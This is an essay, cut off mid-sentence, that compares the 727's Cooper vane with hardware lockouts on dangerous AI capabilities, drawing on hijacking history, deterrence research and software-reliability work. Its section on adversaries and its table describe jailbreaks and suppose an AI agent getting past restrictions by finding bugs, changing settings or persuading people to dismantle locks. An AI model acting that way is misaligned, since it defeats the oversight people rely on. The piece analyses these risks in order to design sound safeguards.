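# The Boeing 727's Cooper vane and the case for hardware lockouts on dangerous AI capabilities

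## What was the Cooper vane, and what would its counterpart in AI be?

A Cooper vane is a small spring-loaded device on the outside of an airliner that keeps the aircraft's rear stairs shut in flight. Airlines fitted it to the Boeing 727, a three-engined passenger jet, after a man known as D. B. Cooper collected a ransom aboard one in 1971 and parachuted from its tail. Moving air turns a paddle, which swings an attached plate under the stairs and holds them shut until the aircraft slows down. The vane works automatically, and nobody on board can switch it off.

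AI developers have a similar problem. A system that can help people with chemistry, computer security or the running of machinery can also help them use these to do harm, and its developer would like to block the harmful uses and keep the rest. Most current restrictions are software. The vane suggests another option, a hardware lockout, which restricts use through a physical mechanism or circuit rather than a program. The evidence on whether such a lock would hold better than software, and which dangers it could guard against, is spread across research on aviation, industrial safety, computer security and machine learning.

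### The hijacking of Flight 305

On the afternoon of 24 November 1971, a man in a business suit paid cash in Portland, Oregon, for a one-way ticket to Seattle. He gave his name as Dan Cooper, which the press later misreported as "D. B." Cooper. The FBI's *The D. B. Cooper Mystery* (2006) describes the hijacking that followed. Shortly after 3 p.m., he handed a flight attendant a note about a bomb in his briefcase, showed her some wires and red sticks, and demanded four parachutes and $200,000 in twenty-dollar bills. In Seattle he exchanged the passengers for the money and parachutes, kept several of the crew, and ordered the pilots to set a course for Mexico City. A little after 8 p.m., somewhere between Seattle and Reno, he jumped from the back of the plane. Nobody has established who he was or whether he survived. The National Archives in Seattle holds the prosecutors' case file, which includes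 experiments that the Air Force and the FBI ran to work out how he had done it.

Cooper used the 727's airstair, a built-in set of stairs that folds down from the underside of the fuselage, beneath the tail. Air & Space's *The 727 Turns Fifty* (2013) traces the stairs to the airlines' wish to operate from smaller airports, where an aircraft with its own stairs doesn't have to wait for someone to bring a set.

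The DB Cooper Forum's *Boeing 727*, a page by enthusiasts of the case, describes two control handles for the rear stairs. One is under a panel on the outside of the lower fuselage. The other is at the top of the stairs, and a person inside the aircraft can reach it only through the rear cabin door, which opens only when the cabin is unpressurised. Cabin pressure therefore kept everyone away from the handle on a normal flight, but someone could reach it in the air if the cabin was unpressurised.

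Cabin pressure was a decent barrier, but Cooper had the crew remove it. *“D.B.Cooper” and the Cooper Vane*, by the airline historian Phil Brooks, records that the aircraft was cruising at 10,000 feet with no cabin pressure when he jumped. The crew could follow his instructions to fly this way because people can breathe at that height without pressurisation. With no pressure holding the door shut, it opened, and he could reach the handle that released the stairs. The stairs did not need hydraulic power, since they drop under their own weight once released, and the cockpit had no control that could overrule the handle.

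An interlock is a device that makes an action impossible while a given condition holds. Cabin pressure had been working as an interlock on the 727's stairs, more or less by accident. But the pilots controlled the pressure, so a hijacker with a bomb could force them to keep the cabin unpressurized.

Boeing already knew that the aircraft would fly well with its stairs down. dfs346, a contributor to an online forum for pilots, copied out passages from a Boeing test report that the FBI has released. On two days in March 1964, the company flew a 727 prototype with the stairs down to simulate a failure of the latch that held them up. At 125 knots (about 144 miles per hour), the stairs fell open by about 8.5 degrees under their own weight and by about 13.5 degrees with hydraulic power. The pilots had to make only a slight adjustment to keep the nose level. This meant that a broken latch was not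 a serious danger, but also that a passenger could open the stairs on purpose and the aircraft would stay steady enough to jump from. The purpose given in the report covers only the broken latch, and a design that passes a test for accidents like this one can still be open to deliberate misuse.

### How the vane works

On the ground, a spring holds the paddle at right angles to the fuselage, across the path the air will take in flight. In this position the plate is clear of the stairs, so passengers and crew can use them as before.

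As the aircraft gathers speed for take-off, air pushes against the paddle. Once the push is stronger than the spring, the paddle swings into line with the airflow, like a weathervane, moving the plate beneath the stairs. Pulling the handle in the cabin still releases the stairs, but the plate stops them from lowering. The airflow holds the plate there for the whole flight, without a latch or motor. After landing, the push weakens and the spring swings the plate clear. Brooks describes the vane as retracting when the aircraft slows, so that the crew can lower the stairs at the gate.

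A little physics explains why so crude an arrangement can tell flight from taxiing. The pressure of moving air on a surface is

$$q = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho v^2$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air and $v$ its speed. Pressure therefore rises with the square of the speed. Take an aircraft taxiing at 20 knots and the same aircraft at 160 knots, the lower end of the range that dfs346 gives for the airspeed at Cooper's jump. The speed differs by a factor of eight and the pressure on the paddle by a factor of 64. (Thin air at altitude does not upset this much, because an airspeed indicator works from that same pressure.) The designer can choose a spring from anywhere inside that wide gap. Airspeed serves here as a separating quantity, something measurable that tells permitted use from forbidden use, and it separates them by a generous margin.

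The vane needs no electricity, crew action or computer code. It responds to wind, so it works the same way whether a criminal, a confused passenger or the captain tries to open the stairs. A contributor replying to dfs346 in *The Boeing airstair tests and DB Cooper* wrote, "There is no override," and pointed out that an armed hijacker who wants to leave therefore has to stay on board with everyone else. The contributor was not sure that this was an improvement. The complaint is fair, and it applies to any lock without an override, because the builders have to be right in advance that nobody will ever have a good enough reason to open it.

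For the 727's stairs in flight that was an easy judgement. No airline passenger service involves lowering them at 10,000 feet.

### What the regulator required, and who objected

The US Federal Aviation Administration proposed a rule in June 1972, after other hijackers had copied Cooper's method. The final rule, *Rear Exit Security*, is dated 24 November 1972, a year to the day after the hijacking. It was published in the Federal Register (37 FR 25354) and took effect on 31 December. Airlines had until late August 1973 to comply. The agency had first proposed six months but allowed eight, to leave time for design, manufacture and installation.

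The government required that every exit through the belly or tailcone of a large passenger jet be "designed and constructed so that it cannot be opened during flight", but left industry to decide how. The rule doesn't mention the 727, or a vane, paddle or spring. It is therefore less specific than the common account that the government ordered airlines to install the Cooper vane. Brooks, for example, writes that it mandated installation on the 727 and two other types with rear stairs, the Douglas DC-9 and the Sud Caravelle. An airline could also have met this requirement by bolting its rear stairs shut permanently, though that might have conflicted with the separate rules on emergency exits.

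The agency put the requirement in both the design standards for transport aircraft and the operating rules for airlines. The operating rules contained the deadline and applied the requirement to aircraft already in service. The design wording has lasted, and appears as section 25.809(h) in an unofficial copy of the regulations on RisingUp, an aviation website.

Several commenters on the proposal also wanted a sign, and the agency agreed. Each exit had to carry a placard, readable from 30 inches, stating that the exit could not be opened in flight. Nothing about the protection was secret, which fitted the agency's stated aim of deterring hijackers by making it clear that hijacking a large jet and escaping by parachute would be "a futile effort". A hijacker could read the placard only after boarding, so the deterrent effect must have depended mostly on people hearing about the protection beforehand.

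Other commenters thought the whole approach was wrong. Some argued that changing the design of an aircraft is a poor way to deal with hijacking, because a hijacker can overcome a simple device and a complicated one adds risk to the operation of the aircraft. If both claims are true, no lock is worth fitting. The Federal Aviation Administration disputed the first, saying it did not believe that a device of simple design would necessarily be simple for a hijacker to overcome. It gave no reason, but the vane supports its view. The mechanism is easy to understand but hard to defeat in flight, because it sits outside the aircraft, where nobody in the cabin can reach it. Making it harder to understand would not make it safer.

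One commenter made a sharper objection, that it was "patently impossible" to add a lock to an emergency exit without statistically reducing the reliability of the exit. The agency replied that it did not believe compliance would have this effect. On the logic, the commenter was right. Suppose that the stairs already fail to open in an emergency on the ground with probability $p$, and that the vane independently sticks in its blocking position with probability $s$. The chance that the exit fails is then

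$$p + s - ps$$

which is larger than $p$ whenever $s$ is above zero, unless the exit was certain to fail anyway. What the agency could sensibly have claimed is that $s$ was very small, so that the loss was a price worth paying. The rule contains no figure for it. Stairs did later fail to open on the ground, and how much that matters belongs with the vane's record in service.

The objectors won outright on one point, a further requirement in the original proposal that a take-off could not begin unless the rear exit was locked. Several commenters considered how an airline would do this. Some of the systems then available would lock the brakes or the throttles on an electrical signal from the stair lock, and the commenters warned that a malfunction in such a system could be catastrophic. A false signal that would cause a delay at the gate could seize the brakes at high speed on the runway. The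 agency agreed and dropped the requirement.

The agency considered two locks for the same stairs and kept the vane, which had no connection to the brakes or engines. A jammed vane makes one exit unusable, while a take-off lock that malfunctioned might have caused the loss of the aircraft. Both are physical locks in a loose sense, but the commenters objected to the take-off lock because of what it was connected to and how much damage a fault could do through that connection.

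The remaining comments were about whether the rule should exist and whom it should cover. One person thought it was unnecessary because every ransom demand should be refused "whatever the cost". The agency disagreed and wanted every possible deterrent. Another person asked for an exemption for air travel clubs because their members seemed unlikely to hijack their own flights. The agency refused and applied the rule to all such operations.

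### Ways to restrict an AI system

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, programs that take in text and produce text in reply. A model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training, which means adjusting them little by little over an enormous number of examples until the output improves. Nobody can yet read the weights and reliably predict what the model will do in a new situation. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Most people never have them, because they use the model through a web page or an app while it runs on a company's computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Developers also connect models to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a robot arm, and a model that carries out tasks with such tools is called an agent.

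Restrictions on these systems fall into four kinds, and what differs between them is the thing that does the stopping.

A **learned control** is a restriction that a model acquires in training. A chatbot asked to write a threatening letter to a neighbour will usually decline, because its developer trained it on many similar requests and rewarded refusals. The refusal comes from the same weights as everything else the model does, not from a line of code that prohibits threatening letters. The term also covers a trained classifier, which is a separate model used only to screen text and block what looks dangerous. Both kinds of restriction depend on a judgement about words, which clever wording can sometimes change. An input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent is called a jailbreak.

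A **configurable control** is an instruction, option or policy that an authorised person can change. For example, a shop might tell its customer-service assistant to discuss only orders and returns, or a parent might switch on a content filter. These controls are useful because they can be changed quickly, but that also makes them weak. Cabin pressure on Flight 305 was a configurable control. The captain had the authority to change it, so in practice anyone who could frighten the captain could change it too.

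An **enforced software control** is a fixed rule in ordinary code that does not depend on the model's judgement. Suppose a household assistant can read the family calendar but has no password for the bank account. A persuasive message might convince the model to pay an invoice, but the bank's computer rejects any request without the password. The control can fail if the code contains mistakes, someone steals credentials, or administrators grant more access than they meant to.

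The vane is a **hardware lockout**. Another example is a switch on the gate of a fenced-in factory robot that breaks the circuit to the motors whenever the gate is open. The robot's arm then stays where it is, whatever commands the AI system steering it issues.

Learned, configurable and enforced software controls together make up software gating, the usual practice today. The border between software gating and a hardware lockout is less clear than the robot example suggests. If the switch on the gate only sends a signal to a computer, and a program there determines whether the motors stop, the switch is a sensor for an enforced software control, however solid the fence. A computer chip that checks for a licence before it runs raises the same difficulty, since a small program inside the chip usually does the checking. A restriction is software if a programming error alone could let the forbidden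 thing happen, even if the restriction includes physical parts.

The robot's gate is a good counterpart to the vane because its position, open or shut, physically separates the safe state from the dangerous one. Much of what worries people about AI has no such physical marker. An explanation of how a toxin attacks the nervous system is the same text whether a medical student or a poisoner asked for it, and producing it takes the same current and the same time. At that point, a lock like the vane has no physical difference to respond to. It would have to act at a stage where the dangerous use requires equipment, materials or machinery that the harmless use does not.

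### Who is trying to get past the lock

How well any of these restrictions holds also depends on who is trying to bypass it. The three adversaries that matter for AI are an outside user who has only the ordinary interface, someone who possesses the hardware or the weights, and the AI system itself. Each kind of control has a most direct way around it.

| | An outside user | Someone who has the hardware or weights | The AI system itself |
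|---|---|---|---|
| Learned control | Finds wording that the training did not prepare the model for | Retrains the model until it stops refusing | Acts on a goal that the training failed to correct |
| Configurable control | Deceives or threatens a person who can change the setting | Changes the setting | Changes the setting if it has access, or persuades someone who does |
| Enforced software control | Finds a bug or steals a password | Runs the model without the surrounding code | Finds a bug or a password in the systems it works with |
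| Hardware lockout | Has no direct way past, unless the mechanism takes orders from software | Dismantles it | Needs a machine it controls, or a person it can persuade, to dismantle it |

Cooper counts as an outside user, even though he was inside the aircraft with what looked like a bomb, because he had only the same access to the stairs as any passenger. He could pull the handle or talk to the crew. Before the vane, that was enough. With a vane fitted, the handle would have done nothing, and threatening the crew would not have helped, because nobody on board could have opened the stairs for him. Software can offer similar protection if nobody within an attacker's reach has the password, but keeping it that way takes discipline because administrators like to be able to get back in.

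The vane offers almost no protection against the aircraft's owner, because anyone with tools and access to a parked aircraft can remove it. Brooks has one at home, which a parts dealer gave him in 1994 at the Mississippi airfield where the hijacked 727 had gone for scrap. He reports that it has no serial number and little value except as a spare. The regulator could ignore this weakness because airlines had no wish to help hijackers and had to answer to it. AI developers cannot always count on the people who hold their models in the same way. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

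The third adversary is the AI agent itself, which has no equivalent in the story of the 727 because the aircraft had no aims of its own. An agent pursues goals in the practical sense that it tries one approach after another until a task is done, and a restriction can become one more obstacle to get around. If the restriction is software, an agent that writes and repairs software may be well placed to find a flaw in it. The agent can't move a metal plate or reconnect a broken circuit unless somebody has wired the mechanism to a computer it can use, but it could still persuade a person to do the work.

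## Did the vane stop parachute hijackings?

The last hijacker to parachute from an American airliner jumped in June 1972, according to Oxford University Press' *D.B. Cooper, Martin McNally, and the Golden Age of Skyjacking*. The jumps therefore stopped five months before the government issued its rule on rear exits, and more than a year before every aircraft needed a vane or something like it.

The vane could be said to have worked if it blocked one way out of an aircraft, deterred hijackings that relied on that exit, or reduced hijacking as a whole. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the last is by far the weakest.

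### The hijackers who copied Cooper

Five hijackers parachuted from airliners in the first half of 1972. Richard LaPoint left a flight from Las Vegas near Denver with $50,000. Richard McCoy obtained $500,000 in San Francisco and jumped near Provo, Utah. Frederick Hahneman took over an Eastern Airlines 727 and jumped at night over Honduras with $303,000. Robb Heady ran across the apron at Reno with a revolver to reach a 727. Martin McNally, the last of the five, had never used a parachute before he jumped over Indiana in the dark at 320 miles per hour, with $500,000 and a small reserve parachute. All five survived and were caught, McNally after nearly a week.

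Most of Cooper's imitators never jumped. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* (1978), the economist William Landes counted seventeen attempts after Cooper's in which the hijacker wanted a ransom and a parachute to escape with. The ransom demands averaged more than $300,000. The authorities caught five of these hijackers after they jumped and nine who had not jumped, and the other three died of gunshot wounds. Landes left out hijackers who asked for a parachute but then had the crew fly them to another country, so the total number who demanded parachutes was somewhat higher.

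So twelve of the seventeen hijackers failed before the rear stairs could help them. A lock on the stairs could have changed events for the other five, but they went to jail or a mental institution anyway.

Landes counted Cooper as the only success in eighteen tries. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used a looser test in *Hijacking Statistics* (1975), where a hijacking is successful if the hijacker controls the flight and reaches a destination or objective. It is "incomplete" if the authorities catch or kill the hijacker during the hijacking or in "hot pursuit". By that test Hahneman and McNally also succeeded, because the police caught them only later. The vane locked the stairs to prevent jumps, so the number of jumps is more useful for judging it than either count of successes. Six men, including Cooper, jumped from an airliner in flight.

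### What the yearly counts can show

The FAA counted 25 hijackings of US airliners in 1971, 27 in 1972, one in 1973 and three in 1974, including failed attempts. These figures and the date of the rule are not enough to establish that the vane caused the drop.

The only airliner hijacking of 1973 took place on 2 January, aboard a flight from Washington to Baltimore. Airlines had to begin searching all passengers and their hand luggage for weapons by 5 January. No other airliner was hijacked that year, and for nearly eight months of that time airlines could legally fly a 727 without a vane.

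The fall had begun even earlier. Of the 27 hijackings in 1972 on the FAA's list, 24 happened between January and July, and one each in August, October and November. Whatever its cause, the drop came before universal screening and the final rule on rear exits.

The authorities were trying many measures against hijacking at once. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) identifies six major ones that began within two and a half years. The table lists them with the dates that matter for the vane.

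| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1970 | Cuba makes hijacking a crime |
| November 1971 | Cooper jumps |
| January 1972 | The FAA orders tighter screening of passengers and baggage |
| 20 June 1972 | The FAA issues its proposal on rear exits |
| 23 June 1972 | McNally begins the last hijacking to end in a parachute jump |
| August 1972 | Airlines must search anyone who fits a profile of hijackers before letting them board |
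| 24 November 1972 | The FAA issues the final rule on rear exits |
| 2 January 1973 | The year's only hijacking of a US airliner |
| 5 January 1973 | Universal screening with metal detectors begins |
| February 1973 | The US and Cuba agree to return or prosecute hijackers; police must be present at passenger checkpoints |
| 28 August 1973 | Deadline for securing rear exits |

Some airlines may have fitted vanes well before the deadline, which slightly strengthens the argument that vanes reduced hijackings. But for vanes to explain the fall, much of the fleet would have needed them by August 1972, when the rule was still a proposal.

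A more promising explanation is that the proposal itself put people off, since the FAA published it in the same week as McNally's jump and nobody jumped again. But people went on hijacking airliners for money. Seven hijackings took place in July, and the FAA lists at least three of them as extortion, so any warning about the stairs had not yet persuaded these hijackers that they could not get away with a ransom.

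The vane was also irrelevant to a large share of the hijackings in the yearly totals. By Landes's figures, 96 per cent of hijackers in 1969 were trying to reach Cuba, so they wanted the aircraft to land. That share had fallen to 25 per cent by 1972, but even then at most 17 of the year's 27 hijackings were parachute attempts of the kind Landes counted. A perfect lock on every rear exit would not have prevented the other ten or more, yet such hijackings disappeared too.

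### What the studies of deterrence found

Landes assumed that a would-be hijacker weighs the likely gains against the likely punishment. He estimated how the quarterly number of US hijackings from 1961 to 1976 varied with the chance of capture, the chance of imprisonment after capture and the length of sentences. About half the quarters had no hijackings, so he also analysed the number of days and the number of flights between hijackings. In both analyses, hijackings were less frequent when capture was more likely and punishment was harsher.

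Landes tested the objection that hijacking had simply been a fad, using the number of hijackings abroad to measure how fashionable the crime was. In his model, fashion had some effect on US hijackings, but the chance of capture had a much larger one. Halving foreign hijackings from 1968 to 1972 would have reduced US hijackings by 15 to 19 per cent, while raising the chance of capture from 0.45 to 0.8 in those years would have reduced them by 55 to 63 per cent.

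He then used the pattern up to the end of 1972 to forecast hijackings through late 1976 without compulsory screening or any further rise in the chance of capture. He forecast 41 to 60 hijackings in addition to the 11 that took place. (His closing summary gives the upper figure as 67, but 60 fits his cost calculations.) He attributed about 55 per cent of the reduction to screening before boarding and the rest to the greater chance of capture once a hijacking had begun.

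This study mentions the change to the rear doors only in a footnote, and its model has no variable for it. Airlines were fitting vanes in the same period, so any hijackings that the vane prevented are included in the 41 to 60. The study can't show that the vane prevented none, but it does give a reason to think the vane prevented few, since parachute hijackers' odds had become very poor before the rule took effect.

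Dugan and colleagues write the bet as a simple inequality. A crime is attractive when

$$pB > (1-p)C$$

where $p$ is the chance of success as the offender sees it, $B$ the benefit of success and $C$ the cost of failure. With one success in eighteen tries, the benefit has to be more than seventeen times the cost. The cost was high, because the eleven parachute hijackers who went to prison received an average of 43 years. Landes concluded that by the end of 1972 the expected returns were low enough to discourage further attempts. The vane could only reduce a chance of success that was already poor, although hijackers may not have known how poor it was.

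Another explanation is imitation. Dugan and colleagues describe a 1986 study by Holden of US hijackings between 1968 and 1972, which found that each successful extortion hijacking led to an average of two more attempts, typically within a couple of months, while failures led to none. This fits the rush of imitators after Cooper, and it suggests that the rush could have ended without a lock. The FAA's count of three successful parachutists and Landes's count of eighteen attempts give a success rate of roughly one in six. At that rate, each attempt leads to an average of $2 \times \tfrac{1}{6} = \tfrac{1}{3}$ further attempts, and the wave dies out. This estimate is rough because Holden's extortion category was wider than parachute hijackings. In principle, the vane could still have helped, because a lock that prevents one success also prevents the attempts that would have followed it.

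Dugan and colleagues went further than Landes by studying hijackings worldwide and testing particular measures. They analysed 826 attempts up to 1985 and estimated how each measure changed the hazard, the rate at which the next attempt arrives. In their model, a measure with coefficient $\beta$ multiplies the hazard by $e^{\beta}$, so a negative coefficient means fewer attempts.

Cuba's decision to make hijacking a crime reduced hijackings of flights from US airports by about 39 per cent (a coefficient of −0.50). The tighter screening of January 1972 did not reduce them. The measures of early 1973 had the largest effect, reducing them by about 80 per cent (a coefficient of −1.60).

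This last figure combines the effects of metal detectors, police at checkpoints and the agreement with Cuba, because the three measures began too close together for the researchers to separate them. (Dugan and colleagues date the agreement to 3 February, and Landes dates it to 15 February.) Landes had reason to doubt that the agreement accounted for most of the effect, because so few hijackers were still heading for Cuba by 1972 that it could have affected only about a quarter of the people deterred by a greater chance of capture.

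Dugan and colleagues did not test the vane. They did check whether the effect of the early-1973 measures was tied to that date by moving the starting point later, and none of the later dates gave a significant result. This is only mild evidence against a separate drop in hijackings when the vane deadline arrived, because US hijackings were already so rare by the summer of 1973 that a new measure could hardly have reduced them further.

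The same early-1973 measures were associated with a fall of about 48 per cent in hijackings from airports outside the US. The spread of metal detectors to other countries may account for some of this. The American rule on rear exits is a much less likely cause, since it applied to operators under US regulation. Hijacking did not stay rare in the US. Dugan and colleagues count 20 attempts on flights from US airports in 1980 and 21 in 1983, long after airlines were required to have metal detectors and secured exits.

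### Other ways to escape

The rule applied only to rear exits, and Landes assumed that a hijacker could still jump from a forward door. He thought the aircraft would probably hit anyone who did, and that this added danger made the crime less attractive. On his account, the vane discouraged parachute hijackings but did not make them impossible.

An extortionist could also escape without a parachute. On 31 July 1972, hijackers took a Delta flight from Detroit to Algiers in an extortion case. That November, three people took a Southern Airways jet to Havana and demanded $2 million. These hijackers relied on a foreign government for their escape, as Cooper had relied on the stairs. The agreement with Cuba did more to close that route than any device on an aircraft could.

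Small private aircraft were a third option, because the rule did not apply to them. The FAA counted four hijackings of such aircraft in 1974, three of which succeeded. None of the three airliner hijackings it counted that year did. But criminals had not moved to small aircraft in large numbers. Hijackings of all aircraft fell from 31 in 1972 to two in 1973, then rose to seven in 1974.

The vane plausibly still deterred some people whom screening would have missed. A metal detector finds guns and knives, but a hijacker can claim to have a bomb. Of the 50 cases involving bombs or explosives in the FAA's statistics, only six are known to have involved real ones. Landes anticipated this objection, arguing that screening makes such a bluff less believable because the crew can ask how a bomb got past the search. But a crew may not want to take the risk, and if the airline pays, the vane still stops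 the hijacker from parachuting off the rear stairs.

The vane could deter only hijackers who knew about it. On 12 July 1980, a young man took over a Northwest Airlines 727 as it taxied at Seattle for a flight to Portland. He said he had a bomb in his briefcase and demanded $100,000 and two parachutes. Bates, in *Skulduggery by Parachute*, tells how a flight attendant slipped Valium into his drink and how his demands shrank to a rental car and three cheeseburgers. He surrendered after about ten hours. The aircraft never took off, so the vane played no part in stopping him. He had picked Cooper's airline, type of aircraft and method almost seven years after the deadline for securing the exits, so either he did not know about the change or it did not deter him.

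### Stairs that opened in flight

The rear stairs of 727s came open in flight at least four times after the rule took effect. This casts doubt on the claim that the vane blocked the stairs, which should be the easiest claim to establish because it does not depend on hijackers' motives.

A summary of the federal investigation, reproduced in the online database Aviation Safety Network (2024), describes a Continental Airlines 727 whose rear stairs opened in flight on 22 March 1984. Before the aircraft left Chicago, a warning light for the stairs was on. A ground worker lowered and raised them and reported that they looked closed. The light stayed on, but the rules allowed the flight to leave after a visual check. After takeoff, the stairs opened by about a foot. The crew shut off the water supply at the back of the aircraft to avoid ice build-up and continued to Denver with 133 people aboard.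 As the aircraft slowed on the runway, the stairs dropped all the way.

The investigators found that if someone pulled the outside handle only partway down, the stairs could look locked when they were not. Leftover hydraulic pressure could hold the stairs up long enough to mislead anyone who checked.

Ten weeks later, on 2 June, the stairs of a TWA 727 opened by about 18 inches after take-off from New York, and the crew returned to land. According to the Aviation Safety Network's entry, a maintenance supervisor had labelled the warning lights "inoperative" and recorded the stairs as "up and locked". Corrosion and dirt had jammed a plunger in the mechanism. The supervisor's staff had checked that the latch was touching the rollers on the stairs, but this contact does not prove that the latch has locked. A TWA maintenance bulletin that explained this was no longer in force.

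Few details are known about a third case, in April 1990. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Exit on Jet Pops Open" reports that an Eastern Airlines 727 bound for Boston returned to Washington's National Airport after its stairs opened shortly after take-off.

The most alarming incident happened on a TWA flight from St. Louis to San Antonio in January 1996. The Los Angeles Times' *Jetliner's Stairs Pop Open During Flight* describes how a cockpit light came on at 35,000 feet and the crew found that the stairs had dropped about two feet. The door between the cabin and the stairs held and kept the cabin pressurized. The captain descended to 3,000 feet and released the cabin pressure. A crew member with a tether around his waist then reached past the door and pulled the handle to raise the stairs. They would not latch, so he tied them up with a rope. None of the 72 people aboard was hurt.

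Bates takes the San Antonio incident as proof that the redesign after Cooper was flawed. He quotes a *USA Today* report that TWA would investigate why a latch designed after the hijacking had failed to keep the stairs closed. His conclusion may be right, but it goes beyond the evidence. The vane does not appear in either of the 1984 summaries, and the faults described there were in the ordinary latch and handle, which the vane did not replace.

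The vane might have been missing or jammed on these aircraft. It might also have been in good order but moved too late, because stairs that had already sagged during the taxi could have blocked its plate. Or it might have worked, catching the stairs after they had opened a foot or two and releasing them when the aircraft slowed. The Continental flight fits this last possibility well, because its stairs fell fully open on the runway.

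Unfortunately, stairs with no vane would have behaved in much the same way. In the 1964 tests that dfs346 copied out, the airflow alone kept unlatched stairs from opening by more than about 8.5 degrees, or 13.5 degrees with hydraulic power. If the moving part of the stairs is ten feet long, a round figure for illustration, its lower end would drop by

$$10 \times \sin 8.5^\circ \approx 1.5 \text{ feet}$$

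or about 2.3 feet with hydraulic power. The openings in the three better-documented incidents were between one and two feet. Boeing flew its tests more slowly than an airliner cruises, so the comparison is loose. It is close enough to show that the size of the gap can't settle whether a vane was holding the stairs.

Walking down the stairs in flight could show whether the vane was blocking them. A person's weight would push free-hanging stairs further open, but a plate underneath would hold them in place. Nobody tried this on any of the four flights, and no hijacker is on record as having tried it. Confidence that the vane blocked the stairs therefore comes more from its design than from its history.

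The vane's effect on ground operations is just as hard to measure. In 1996 a TWA spokesman told *USA Today* that the stairs sometimes got stuck and needed service before an aircraft could leave the gate. He did not blame the vane, but a vane stuck in its blocking position would cause this problem, and one commenter had predicted such a loss of reliability in 1972. The spokesman also said he knew of no other case of the stairs causing trouble in flight, although a TWA aircraft had turned back to New York with its stairs open in 1984. Because his account was incomplete and there is no published count of vanes that jammed or failed to engage, nobody can say how reliable the device was in service.

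## Why might a simple mechanism be more reliable than a learned or configurable control?

The design of a device like the Cooper vane is a reasonable basis for trusting it, even without a count of its failures. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) that testing is not enough for a system people depend on, because engineers also need to know how it works, how it fails and why it has the properties that matter. A mechanic can learn all of this about a vane in a few minutes, but nobody can yet learn it about a large language model.

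Four features make the vane look dependable: it has few states; it responds to airflow, which a hijacker cannot fake; nobody on board has the authority to switch it off; and a worn vane affects only its own aircraft. Some of these features come from the vane being simple and fixed, not from its being hardware, so a short rule in ordinary software can share them.

### Few states

The vane has one input, the force of the airflow, and one output, the position of the plate. An engineer could test it in a wind tunnel across the whole range of speeds. Because the paddle moves smoothly as the force increases, a vane that works at 100 knots and at 120 will almost certainly work at 110.

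An engineer can make a hinge stronger than it needs to be, but there is no obvious way to do the same for a program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that programs fail on particular combinations of events that nobody foresaw, rather than under too much of some identifiable stress. A program's success in one case is also little evidence that it will work in a similar one.

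A short rule gets around this by having so few cases that a computer can check them all. Ten yes-or-no inputs give $2^{10}$, or 1,024. A learned control has to deal with free text, and a message of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take

$$50{,}000^{100} \approx 10^{470}$$

forms. Most of them are gibberish, but a chatbot accepts gibberish too, and no test programme could cover more than a speck of them.

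This advantage comes from simplicity. Littlewood and Strigini had sometimes heard people propose "build it in hardware instead" as a solution to unreliable software. They thought this usually didn't help, because hardware that did an equally complicated job could be just as hard to check. But they acknowledged that working in hardware may discourage complexity, though it also means fewer functions. A thermostat made from a strip of metal that bends as it warms can do little except switch the heating on and off. A designer who replaces the strip with a computer can add features at almost no extra cost, but each one adds cases to test.

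Unlike the vane, a short rule also depends on a processor and usually an operating system, and a fault in either can make it fail. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) mentions that a nuclear protection system can in principle consist of a few lines of code with no operating system. Such a system is much closer to the vane than a permission check inside a large online service is. The vane has hidden complications too, since a wind tunnel test of a new one does not cover ten years of ice, dirt and corrosion.

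### A signal that is hard to fake

A hijacker inside the cabin could fool the vane only by slowing the air outside. He could order the pilots to fly slowly, but as long as the spring releases the plate only well below the aircraft's stalling speed, they could not fly slowly enough and stay in the air. The only practical way to reduce the airflow enough is to land, and then he could no longer escape by parachute. Cabin pressure does not depend on flight in this way, so Cooper could have the crew depressurize the cabin.

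The Cooper vane's being physical matters a good deal because a program receives airspeed as a number from a sensor. Anyone who can alter that number in transit can make the program act on a false airspeed without changing the airflow.

Software has an excellent substitute when the only thing to establish is who is asking. It can demand a secret. If the secret is a random string of 128 binary digits, an attacker with 5,000 guesses succeeds with probability

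$$\frac{5{,}000}{2^{128}} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-35}$$

and no spring is that dependable. The usual trouble is that people lend, lose and leak their secrets. A password also shows only that the sender had it, and reveals nothing about what the sender will do with the answer. A learned control tries to judge that from the wording of the request, which is entirely in the hands of the person under suspicion.

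### No one on board with the authority to switch it off

A hijacker could not get the stairs lowered in flight by threatening the crew of a 727 fitted with a Cooper vane, because the crew had no way to release them. If Boeing had added a release lever in the cockpit, a hijacker could have forced the crew to use it, and the vane would have been much less useful despite still being a physical device. The protection comes from the control being fixed, so that the attacker can't change it or make someone else change it. A bank's computer that rejects payments without a password has this property too, as long as the attacker can't trick or threaten anyone who could supply one.

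A metal vane does prevent remote tampering, because someone who wants to remove it has to visit a parked aircraft with tools. If a software rule accepts changes over a network, anyone with the right credentials can change it from anywhere, including an attacker who stole those credentials from an administrator with a phishing email.

A configurable control lacks this property by definition. A learned control may have no switch, but the user's message goes into the same computation that produces the refusal, so any message might change the outcome.

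### Repeated tries

Suppose that a gate wrongly lets a forbidden request through with probability $p$ on each try, and that the tries are independent. An attacker with $n$ tries gets at least one request through with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* uses the same formula for the chance that a control program fails at least once over many inputs. If a gate stops 999 of every 1,000 requests ($p = 0.001$), an attacker who makes 5,000 requests ($n = 5{,}000$) has about a 99.3 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

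The vane never faced anything like 5,000 tries. Landes counted seventeen parachute attempts after Cooper's, and the same gate would have had only a 1.7 per cent chance of failing at least once in seventeen tries. Trying the stairs required a hijacking, which would likely lead to a long prison sentence, while trying a chatbot takes a few seconds. Some of the vane's apparent strength therefore comes from a shortage of attackers, which is a result of its physical setting. A company can limit tries in software by slowing down or closing suspicious accounts, though a determined attacker may open more.

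### How much testing can show

If repeated tries are so effective, $p$ has to be very small, and somebody has to show that it is. A tester who wants 99 per cent confidence that $p$ is below 1 in 10,000 needs enough trials without a failure that

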